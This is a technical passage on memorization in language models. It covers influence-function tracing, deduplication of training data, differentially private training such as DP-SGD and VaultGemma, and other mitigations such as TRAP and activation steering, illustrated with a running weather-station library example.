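If the model gives a function name on the weather-station page a probability of 0.99, the factor $(1-p)$ shrinks that token's gradient to 1% of its odds-based size. A word in a comment with a probability of 0.5 keeps 50%. The ordinary calculation can therefore give most of the credit to words unrelated to the answer and very little to the memorized function name. Averaging scores over all the tokens in a document makes the function name even harder to detect.

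Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught it each fact. In one task, the documents taught the model that a new function always returned a certain value. The researchers then asked the model about the function in a format that never appeared in training and checked whether the highest-ranked documents were the ones about that function. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time and another method, TRAK, about 90%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, EK-FAC's rate fell to 45% and TRAK's to under 10%. Most other gradient-based methods did poorly regardless of the number of documents per fact.

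These methods therefore work best when an answer has only one source, which helps in tracing rare answers if the search includes that source. But BM25, a simple search engine formula that ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with a query, did well throughout because the functions had unique names. The weather-station library's function names are also distinctive, so a keyword search would probably be the easiest way to find its page.

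Replacing the ordinary loss with the odds-based one and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document greatly improved the results. In one of the hardest tests, the success rate of a simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100%. On a separate set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, the removal reduced accuracy by 8% in the original version and by 40% with the new loss. With EK-FAC, the reduction rose from 30% to 46%. The earlier studies of Anthropic's and Cohere's models used the ordinary loss, so they may have ranked some documents too low. However, all the answers in the test with invented facts were single tokens, and it is unclear how well the corrections work for long outputs.

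Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on models trained from scratch. They trained one model on the full dataset and a second without any sentence that showed a certain grammatical feature or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model learned the feature or fact, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method should rank them highly.

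The results varied widely. For sentences with "there is" or "there are" and a word such as "few", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For reflexive words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%. For facts, it was at most 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. In a closer look at the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Their high scores may reflect a real effect, since frequent mentions of a city make the model more likely to guess it, but the model did not learn the fact from these sentences.

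Retraining also showed that some facts depended little on the sentences that stated them. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. After the removal, the new model failed on 261 of these but still answered the other 60% or so correctly, though the questions were multiple-choice and it may have guessed some answers. The researchers included only facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times, because they expected the models to learn too little from fewer mentions, so the test provides no evidence about facts with a single source.

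*Scalable influence and fact tracing for large language model pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an influence method called TrackStar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it did worse than BM25 at finding documents that stated a given fact. This comparison doesn't show whether rare facts depend on fewer documents. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which influence scores favored training examples that looked like the query over those with a similar meaning. It also cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) on large language models, in which large scores sometimes corresponded to negligible changes in the model's behavior.

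There is also evidence that the scores identify training examples that affect a model's behavior. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Cohere model and removed the documents that ranked highest for its correct answers. After retraining, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of good and harmful responses, and removing the highest-ranked examples consistently reduced the harmful behavior that the data caused. Both tests removed groups of examples, however, and a method can identify an influential group while misjudging individual documents. Influence functions are therefore better suited to finding documents that may have contributed to an answer than to proving that a particular document produced it.

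### Testing a suspected copy

Suppose the answer to the station's owner contains ten lines identical to the sample script on the library's page. A search can find the match, but thousands of other scripts may contain similar lines. To find out whether the answer depended on the page, researchers would have to remove the page and its near-duplicates, retrain the model several times, and check how often the lines still appeared. If they became much rarer, the page was probably their source.

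If researchers remove only the page itself and a forum post also quoted the script, the retrained model might still produce the lines, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the original model had not copied them. If the retrained model instead lost only the function names, the original answer depended on the page for just those few strings. An influence score for the whole page could be as high in that case as for a word-for-word copy.

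## Removing duplicates before training

Before training, developers routinely delete most of the repeated text in their data because repeats waste computing power and make copying more likely. This step, called deduplication, also tests the expectation about niche prompts. If models copied mainly because a prompt had only one matching source, deduplication would not reduce copying much, since it leaves that source in place.

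### Finding duplicates

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns each document into a short number. Identical documents get the same number, so a program can delete any document whose number has already come up. *K2-V2* (2025) describes how developers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence prepared the data for an open model with 70 billion parameters. Exact hashing reduced their initial 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion, a cut of about 18%.

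Exact hashing misses a copy with a single changed word, so developers also look for near-duplicates. Suppose the weather-station page contains the line "plug in the cable and call open_port before you call read_memory", and another site's copy has "adapter" in place of "cable". A program cuts each line into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. With three-word shingles, each line has nine, starting with "plug in the". The changed word falls in three of them, so the lines share six. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two lines together:

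$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{12} = 0.5$$

One word makes this much difference only because the line is short. If two 500-word pages differ in one word, five-word shingles give a similarity of 491/501, or 0.98. A common threshold for calling two documents duplicates is 0.8, and these pages would still reach it if 11 scattered words differed.

Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long. C4, a collection of 360 million web pages, has about 65 quadrillion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. It gives every shingle a random number and records the smallest number on each page. In the example, each of the 12 different shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the records of the two lines match only if that shingle is one of the six they share. The chance of a match is therefore 6/12, which is the Jaccard similarity.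 Repeating this with many sets of random numbers and counting the matches gives an estimate of how similar two pages are without comparing their text.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 9,000 sets of random numbers in 450 groups of 20. Their program compared two documents directly only if all 20 records matched in at least one group. The chance of this is

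$$1-(1-J^{20})^{450}$$

which is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8 and 0.04% for a similarity of 0.5. For each pair that passed, they calculated the real Jaccard similarity and the share of tokens left unchanged by editing one document into the other. If both were above 0.8, they counted the documents as duplicates.

Another method finds passages that recur in otherwise different documents. It sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single scan finds them all. When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, Lee and colleagues deleted the passage from one of them. They had checked repeats of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental matches, and doubled the length to be safe.

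### Copying before and after

Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, even though its makers had already deleted repeated paragraphs. Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate method marked 3.04% of C4's documents as duplicates, and their repeated-passage method marked 7.18% of its tokens. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figures were 13.63% and 19.4%.

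They then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
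| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying to about a tenth of its previous rate, and the models predicted new text no worse than before. When the researchers prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of a training document that had near-duplicates, its continuation closely matched the real one more than 40% of the time. Even the models trained on deduplicated data copied more from these documents than from documents that had always been unique, which suggests that deduplication missed some repeats.

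Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how much more often models reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared. A string with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If the models had matched the frequencies in their data, it would have appeared 10 times as often. Strings with one copy very rarely appeared.

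Text that recurs ten times on the web is often standard wording that would be easy to predict anyway, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. Kandpal and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two of Lee and colleagues' models, one trained on the original C4 and the other trained without repeated passages. They generated a million samples from each. The first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

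These models are old and small, and most of the tests used no prompt, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the direction of the result is hard to reconcile with the expectation about niche prompts, because deduplication kept nearly every rare page in the training data and most of the copying still disappeared.

### Near-copies that escape

Deduplication never catches everything. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found less memorization in models trained on the deduplicated versions of C4, but suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some repeats. In the test by Liu and colleagues, models retrained without any exact copies still completed up to 40% of passages, which shows how much the remaining near-copies can matter. Many of the sequences removed in *Train Once, Answer All* were software license headers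 and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such versions contribute. They trained four small models further on data that included artificial 100-token sequences and altered versions of each one. They then checked how reliably the finished models' predictions revealed that a sequence had been in the data, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

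| Altered version | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two versions with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore had more effect than one exact copy. The paraphrases had less effect than versions with 15 random replacements, even though those replacements damaged the meaning. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording had more effect. Altered versions also made the original easier to extract, by a similar amount.

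Shilov and colleagues searched for such versions in SlimPajama, a collection whose makers had deleted nearly half of the original data as near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each also had more than 20,000 versions within 50 edits. Deleting every version that shared a run of 50 tokens with the sequence would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. Each of these is worth more than 0.3 exact copies, so together they are worth at least 750 if their effects add up. Shilov and colleagues deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences and do not expect a typical passage to have many altered versions. A page that many sites have reformatted could therefore remain easy to copy after deduplication, but this effect does not make a page with only one version on the web any easier to copy.

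Texts that share almost no wording may also act as repeats for larger models, and methods that match wording cannot find them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, calculated how training on each of 1,000 English web texts, and on their translations into Chinese, French and German, would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, a text and its translation often changed the parameters in directions no more alike than two unrelated texts did. The directions were clearly more similar in more capable models.

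Kazdan and colleagues did not test whether translations make copying more likely. For the weather station, a German translation of the page would repeat every function name but none of the English sentences. A capable model trained on both versions would have two chances to learn the names and one to learn the English wording, so the translation should help it write a working script more than recite the page.

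### Deleting the only source

Deduplication can also delete information that exists nowhere else. Much of the text that Lee and colleagues' method caught in C4 was computer-generated and identical except for names, places and dates. In one pair, one page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, so deleting either page would remove its route. The same could happen to technical manuals. If a manufacturer used one 500-word template for two weather stations and changed only the model name and a few function names, the pages could easily score above 0.8, and the program would delete the documentation for one of the stations.

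It also matters which copy is kept. The K2-V2 developers preferred copies from curated collections to pages from general web crawls, and newer copies to older ones. They found that small groups of near-duplicates were often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Keeping only the newest version would lose anything that an update had removed, such as the instructions for a discontinued product.

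Deduplication can delete unique documents by accident. For exact hashing, the K2-V2 developers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a repeat but occasionally flags a new document as one. They set this error rate at one in a thousand. At that rate, a full filter would wrongly delete about 40 million of 40 billion different documents.

Searching for repeated passages can go wrong in a stranger way. The sorted list of positions for a very large collection is expensive to build, so developers usually split the data into parts, or shards, and search each one separately. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a passage that occurs twice or more in one shard may then lose all its copies there. If the program distributes $C$ copies at random over $N$ shards, the expected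 number left is

$$C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 100 shards, this gives:

| Copies before | Expected copies after |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 500 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

A passage with two copies nearly always survives, but one with a thousand copies usually disappears altogether. Losing a license this way hardly matters, but losing the weather-station page, with its thousand mirrors, would remove the library's only documentation from the data.

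Wang and colleagues at Tencent also examined what repeated passages contain. After near-duplicate removal, lines that occurred at least twice still made up 45.8% of the text in their data. The most frequent were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. So they count the copies of each passage across the whole collection and keep more copies of short or infrequent passages. Before counting, they replace numbers with a placeholder in prose but not in code, so two sentences that differ only in a price or a measurement count as the same. Models trained on data prepared this way did better overall than models trained with the other methods they tried. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes another way to avoid losing information, SoftDedup, which gives repeated documents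 less weight in training instead of deleting them.

### Repetition that developers put back

A deduplicated collection doesn't mean that the model trains on each document once. The K2-V2 developers treat the number of copies as a sign of quality, since people tend to keep and repost useful pages. After deleting the copies, they repeated the remaining web documents according to how many copies each had had:

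| Copies before deduplication | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

Under this scheme, the weather-station page and its thousand mirrors would together count as ten copies. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with planted texts, models trained on less than a hundredth as much data recited almost nothing from excerpts with eight copies. The page would therefore be much harder for the model to recite than before deduplication, although the model would still train on it several times.

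Some documents appear in the training data in more than one form. The K2-V2 data includes most of its code files twice, once in their original form and once rearranged for fill-in-the-middle training. Many of its best web pages also appear a second time with computer-generated questions and answers at the end. A sample script with no duplicate on the web could therefore appear in training at least twice.

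Developers can also train on the whole collection more than once, and this kind of repetition affects rare pages most directly. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate at which a small model reproduced training strings, regardless of how many copies of each string there were. At that rate, going from one pass to four would make copying about nine times as common. The effect varies a lot, though. In Lee and colleagues' deduplicated models, a second pass raised copying by only 20% to 40%, and in their model trained on the original data, copying fell. For a page that a model would reproduce once in a trillion tries, even a ninefold increase makes no practical difference.

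*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to about four passes over a whole collection did almost no harm to general quality. Its own experiments show that repeating a small part of the data many times is much worse. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and drew 10% of the training tokens from a small pool of repeated documents. They kept the total amount of training constant and varied the number of repeats, so more repeats meant a smaller pool.

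The largest model did worst at an intermediate pool size of about 4.5 million tokens, with each document appearing about 155 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computing power. If the repeated tokens had been useless but harmless, the loss would have been equivalent to about 10% of the computing power, so the repetition also made the rest of the training less effective. Researchers who saw this pattern in earlier experiments suggested that such a pool is small enough for the model to memorize and large enough to take up much of its capacity.

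The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Extending the trend gives about eight repeats for a model with 7 billion parameters but an impossible value of less than one for a model with 70 billion, so the trend cannot continue that far. If memorizing repeated text does take capacity away from other things, deduplication should leave a model more room for rare subjects.

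### Pages that occur once

Deduplication cannot remove the dependence on single examples that Feldman's theorem requires, because singletons have no copies to delete. It also creates more singletons. If a page documenting a software library has a thousand mirrors, removing them leaves one document, and a model that learns the library's function names has to learn them from that document.

In Meeus and colleagues' experiment with near-duplicates, the questions that appeared once depended most on a single training record, and the models reproduced their answers least. This suggests that deduplication, which leaves only one copy of a repeated page, should make the model more dependent on that copy and less likely to reproduce it.

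Deduplication may also make answers to rare requests worse. Lee and colleagues note that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, require memorization, and that they did not study whether deduplication harms these tasks. When Jain and colleagues tested models on cloud-service functions, the models made far more valid calls to functions that appeared often in public code. Several pages that use the same function names in different sentences would help the weather station's owner most. Near-duplicate removal would normally keep all of those pages but reduce a thousand identical copies to one.

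## Differential privacy and other limits on memorization

Deduplication still leaves one copy of each rare page in the training data, and differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from that copy. Differential privacy can also be used to test whether accuracy on rare cases depends on single examples. If it does, models trained this way should do worse on those cases.

### What the guarantee covers

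A private training procedure is partly random, so running it twice on the same data produces two different models. Differential privacy requires that changing one record in the data hardly changes the probability of any result. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, give the standard definition. A procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $Z$ and $Z'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

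$$\Pr[M(Z) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(Z') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ (epsilon) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of a result, and $\delta$ (delta) is a very small extra allowance. The result is the trained model, but the limit also applies to anything later produced with it, such as its answer to a prompt.

With $\epsilon = 2$, the factor $e^\epsilon$ is about 7.4. If a prompt would lead to a certain output 1% of the time without a given record in the training data, it can lead to that output at most about 7.4% of the time, plus $\delta$, with the record included.

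The guarantee is strongest for outputs that would be very unlikely without the record. If a model that never saw the weather-station page would write out the page's sample script once in a billion tries, training on the page at $\epsilon = 2$ can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a billion. Short answers that the model could partly guess have much less protection. If it would guess a function's name 12% of the time without the page, training on the page could raise that to 88%. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes differential privacy as provably preventing label memorization, but at $\epsilon = 2$ this is true only of labels that are hard to guess.

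### Clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw each batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Calculate the gradient separately for each record. The gradient describes how the record would move the model's parameters.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a threshold $C$, shorten it to $C$ without changing its direction.
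4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and move the parameters.

Written as an equation, with $W_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $B$ for the batch size, $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$ and $n_t$ for the noise, each step is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \eta\, n_t$$

If the clipping threshold $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is and a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1. Records that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients, so clipping usually weakens the effect of unusual pages the most.

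The developers then have to account for the total, because every step could reveal a little about a record. Over $T$ steps and $n$ records, the noise has to be on the order of

$$\frac{C\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}}{n\,\epsilon}$$

Four times as many steps therefore need about twice as much noise, and twice as many records need half as much.

The model can still learn patterns that many records share. If a thousand records in a batch push the parameters in the same direction, their combined push is up to a thousand times as strong as the push from a detail that occurs in only one record, while the noise stays the same.

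### Text repeated in several records

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same text appears in $k$ records, the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$, a property called group privacy.

| Records containing the text | Largest possible factor at $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 5 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 485 million |

The allowance $\delta$ grows too. With three copies, the guarantee barely limits how likely an output can become if it started with a 1% chance, and with 11 copies it sets no limit even for an output that started with a chance of one in a billion. The weather-station page and its thousand mirrors would have no meaningful protection, so developers who want the guarantee to cover a text need to remove its duplicates first. These factors are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from repeated text than they allow.

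### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025), which Google published in October, describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The model was the largest openly available one of this kind. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as its Gemma 2 models, and its privacy guarantee is $\epsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

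The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, each protected separately. Google also sampled documents from its better sources up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the factor is $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million.

Each update used about 518,000 sequences, which 2,048 of Google's AI chips processed in 64 rounds. Google kept the sequences short partly to make batches of this size feasible. Over 100,000 updates, the model trained on each sequence about four times on average. The noise in any one direction was typically 0.61 times the most that a single sequence could contribute, so it did not completely hide a sequence's contribution to an update. But across a billion parameters, the noise added up to about 19,000 times one sequence's largest contribution, which is why such training needs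 huge batches.

To test for memorization, VaultGemma's developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations within a 10% edit distance. The test detected memorization in every earlier Gemma model but not in VaultGemma.

The test found nothing in a million samples, so the true rate is probably below three in a million. If the samples were representative, up to about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion training sequences could still be extractable. The test could not detect memorized strings shorter than 50 tokens, such as a phone number or a function name, or passages that would come out only after many attempts. The guarantee does not prevent the model from memorizing heavily repeated text, but the test found none of that either.

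Training with differential privacy made the model much less capable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests for VaultGemma, the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science, multiple choice) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
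| SIQA (social situations, multiple choice) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (facts, no choices given) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. VaultGemma lost the most on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on remembering individual facts, where it kept only 28% of Gemma 3's score. On the multiple-choice tests, after subtracting the score expected from guessing, it kept about 39% on HellaSwag, 58% on ARC-E and 80% on SIQA. Gemma 3 also had newer data and training methods, so privacy does not account for the whole gap.

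### Why rare cases cost more

Feldman proved that privacy necessarily reduces accuracy on data with a long tail. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal a singleton's label, a private learner's chance of predicting it correctly is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times that of the best guess, plus $\delta$. With ten equally likely labels and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this limit is about 16%. Group privacy gives looser limits for subpopulations with a few examples: 27% with two examples, 45% with three and 74% with four.

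The accuracy lost to privacy therefore differs between groups in the same dataset. Feldman's figures for learners with limited memorization, which lost more accuracy when they had fewer training examples, also apply to private learners at about $\epsilon = 1.8$. The loss also grows with the number of subpopulations. With 50,000 examples and ten labels, a group with 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, roughly twice as much as a group with 5,000 subpopulations. Feldman suggests that developers could even out the losses by giving some groups a weaker privacy guarantee, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk.

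Differential privacy limits how much information a model can hold about its training data. When $\delta$ is zero and the records are independent, the limit at $\epsilon = 2$ is at most 2.9 bits per record, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$ is about 2.9 doublings. Brown and colleagues showed that a near-optimal learner in their next-bit problem had to store hundreds of bits about a 500-bit singleton, so no learner with this guarantee could come close to the best accuracy. They also point out that a successful learner in these problems has to memorize the data most likely to be sensitive, which are unique examples from small subpopulations, including their peculiar details.

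Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied how clipping and noise produce these unequal costs in a small image classifier. In their model, each picture contains a feature common to its whole class and a pattern that varies from picture to picture. A classifier can learn the common feature, or it can memorize the varying patterns, which helps it with unusual pictures. Noise weakens both, but the second kind of learning suffers more. (They compare upper limits on the error, so this is not strict proof that unusual pictures always do worse.)

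Their experiments agree with the theory. On artificial data, private classifiers were almost perfect when the common feature was strong but did badly when it was weak, even where ordinary classifiers succeeded by memorizing the patterns. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary classifiers were about equally accurate on typical and unusual test pictures, while classifiers trained with $\epsilon = 8$ were markedly less accurate on the unusual ones. The researchers judged how unusual a picture was by how much it added to the variation within its class, which only indirectly measures how few similar pictures there were in training.

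### False statements by private models

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when a private language model hasn't learned a rare fact, it often makes something up instead of leaving the fact out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI products and related subjects and 231 on science, all written after the model's original training data ended. They made sure that several articles mentioned the same AI subjects, so that a private model had a chance to learn about them.

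They then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. A second model broke the text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the article supported.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, $\epsilon = 16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
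| Private, $\epsilon = 8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the AI articles by nearly five points, and private fine-tuning removed most or all of that gain. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a similar gain on the science articles, whose subjects had often appeared in the original model's training data, and private fine-tuning kept about a third of it. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, although even the gains from ordinary fine-tuning were small.

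Five computer science students also rated claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles with higher automatic scores, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims and 43% of the private model's claims ($\epsilon = 16$) to be true. The real articles supported 54% and 32% of the claims, respectively. The automatic checker often disagreed with the students about individual claims, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

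Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on VaultGemma. On the AI articles, 43.2% of its claims were correct, compared with 49.4% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model that trained on the same mixture but is about twice as large. On the science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.3%. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before any of the science articles existed, scored 39.1% on them. So VaultGemma was hardly more accurate about these articles than GPT-2 XL, even though it had probably trained on them with differential privacy.

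They suggest that noise spreads a model's probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. To illustrate this, they took 25,000 possible statements about which person eats which food in which place, declared 2,000 of them true, and counted how often one word followed another in 200 true examples. A model built from these counts produced some false combinations even before they added noise. Adding noise to every count, including the zeros, gave some probability to pairs of words that had never occurred together, and the share of false statements rose steadily with the noise. The fine-tuned GPT-J models also spread their probability at each position over more tokens as the privacy guarantee became stricter.

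In the singleton-rate account of hallucination, the best learner makes errors only on facts it has never seen. Private training adds errors on facts that were in the data. To measure how many repetitions a private model needs, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact occurred between 1 and 60 times per pass, for 15 passes. Without privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With private training at $\epsilon = 30$, it needed 60 occurrences per pass, or 900 in total. At $\epsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of the facts.

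Those thresholds don't apply directly to a model like VaultGemma, because the same ratio of noise to clipping threshold gives a much stronger guarantee when each record has only a tiny chance of being in a batch. In the GPT-2 test, noise of 0.5 to 0.7 times the clipping threshold corresponded to an $\epsilon$ of 30 to 13, whereas VaultGemma's 0.61 corresponded to 2. The test still shows that noise can prevent learning well beyond what the guarantee requires, since group privacy puts no meaningful limit on learning a fact that occurs 900 times.

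If the weather station's owner used a private model, it would almost certainly not reproduce the one page about the library. It would also be unlikely to give the correct function names, and the GPT-J results suggest that it would often invent some.

### Penalizing what only part of the data supports

DP-SGD clips and adds noise to everything, whether a record teaches something general or something only it contains. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tried to separate the two during fine-tuning. They split the data in half at random and train a reference model on one half. They then train the model they want to release on the other half, with a penalty wherever it becomes more confident than the reference. For a token to which the two models give probabilities $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is

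$$-\log p + w \cdot \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} - c\right)$$

where $w$ is the strength of the penalty and $c$ is the advantage allowed, usually zero. If both models give a common word a probability of 0.3, there is no penalty. If the model gives a customer's code a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.0001, the penalty is large. Above the allowed advantage, a strength of 1 cancels the training push toward the token, and a greater strength reverses it.

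In one experiment on rare examples, they fine-tuned models on 2,000 records of invented job applicants. For most records, the model had to find contact details in the text. For 20 of them, it had to give the applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the input. Without a defense, the models memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly, and much more strongly than when they were trained on only those 20 records.

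The difference came from when training stopped. Developers usually stop once predictions on held-out data no longer improve. Predictions on the easy majority kept improving for several passes, and each pass exposed the models to the 20 numbers again. A model can therefore memorize rare examples more when they are part of an otherwise learnable dataset than when it trains on them alone. But the models memorized four-digit answers, and the test prompts named the exact applicant.

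The penalty reduced memorization of the numbers to nearly the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss of accuracy on held-out data. DP-SGD reached the same level only when its prediction error was several times that of the undefended model. The test used only 20 secrets, so small differences between the methods mean little. TRAP has no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

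TRAP changes what the model learns, so it limits storage as well as output. It probably also removes useful rare knowledge. If the weather-station page is in the released model's half of the data, the reference model won't have learned the function names, and the penalty will apply to them as it would to an applicant's favorite number. The researchers measured usefulness by average prediction error, which a few lost facts would hardly affect. The favorite numbers also had no use beyond the records that contained them. If both halves contained copies of the page, the reference model would learn the names too, which would reduce or remove the penalty, so TRAP, like differential privacy, has the least effect on repeated text.

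Goldfish loss, the token-skipping method that the Apertus developers used, also works during training. In tests by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, it barely reduced memorization of names, codes and diagnoses. A short string is less likely than a long one to contain a skipped token. If training skips 2% of tokens, a four-token function name has a 92% chance of losing none of them, while a 500-token passage has a chance of about 1 in 24,000. The model can memorize nearly all of a page and still have gaps that stop it from reciting the whole page. Goldfish loss is therefore better suited to preventing long verbatim copies than to protecting short secrets, and for the same reason it should leave most rare facts intact.

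### Changing how a finished model runs

Other methods change how the model computes its output without changing its trained parameters. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They find positions where the model is unusually confident compared with a reference model that had less exposure to the same texts. From these positions they calculate one direction for detecting similar internal states and another for making the memorized token less likely. While the model writes, they apply the second direction only where the first gives a strong enough signal.

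Steering reduced the share of tested training sequences that the models completed exactly with greedy decoding from 89.3% to 7.0% in Pythia 6.9B and from 52.9% to 6.9% in Pythia 2.8B. It also made the models worse at predicting other text, raising their perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) by 50% and 30%, respectively.

Steering was less effective for personal records that appeared more often in the fine-tuning data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 77% of records that had three copies, and steering cut this to 1%. For records with eight copies, steering cut reproduction only from 100% to 84%. A more cautious setting, which intervened only after two strong signals in a row, did less damage to the model's other abilities but did not reduce reproduction of records with eight copies.

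The researchers note that an isolated strong signal can also reflect legitimate learning. A correct function name from the weather-station page could produce one, because the reference would be unlikely to predict it. The two-signal setting might leave a one-token name unaffected, but most function names are longer. The researchers did not test how steering affects rare facts.

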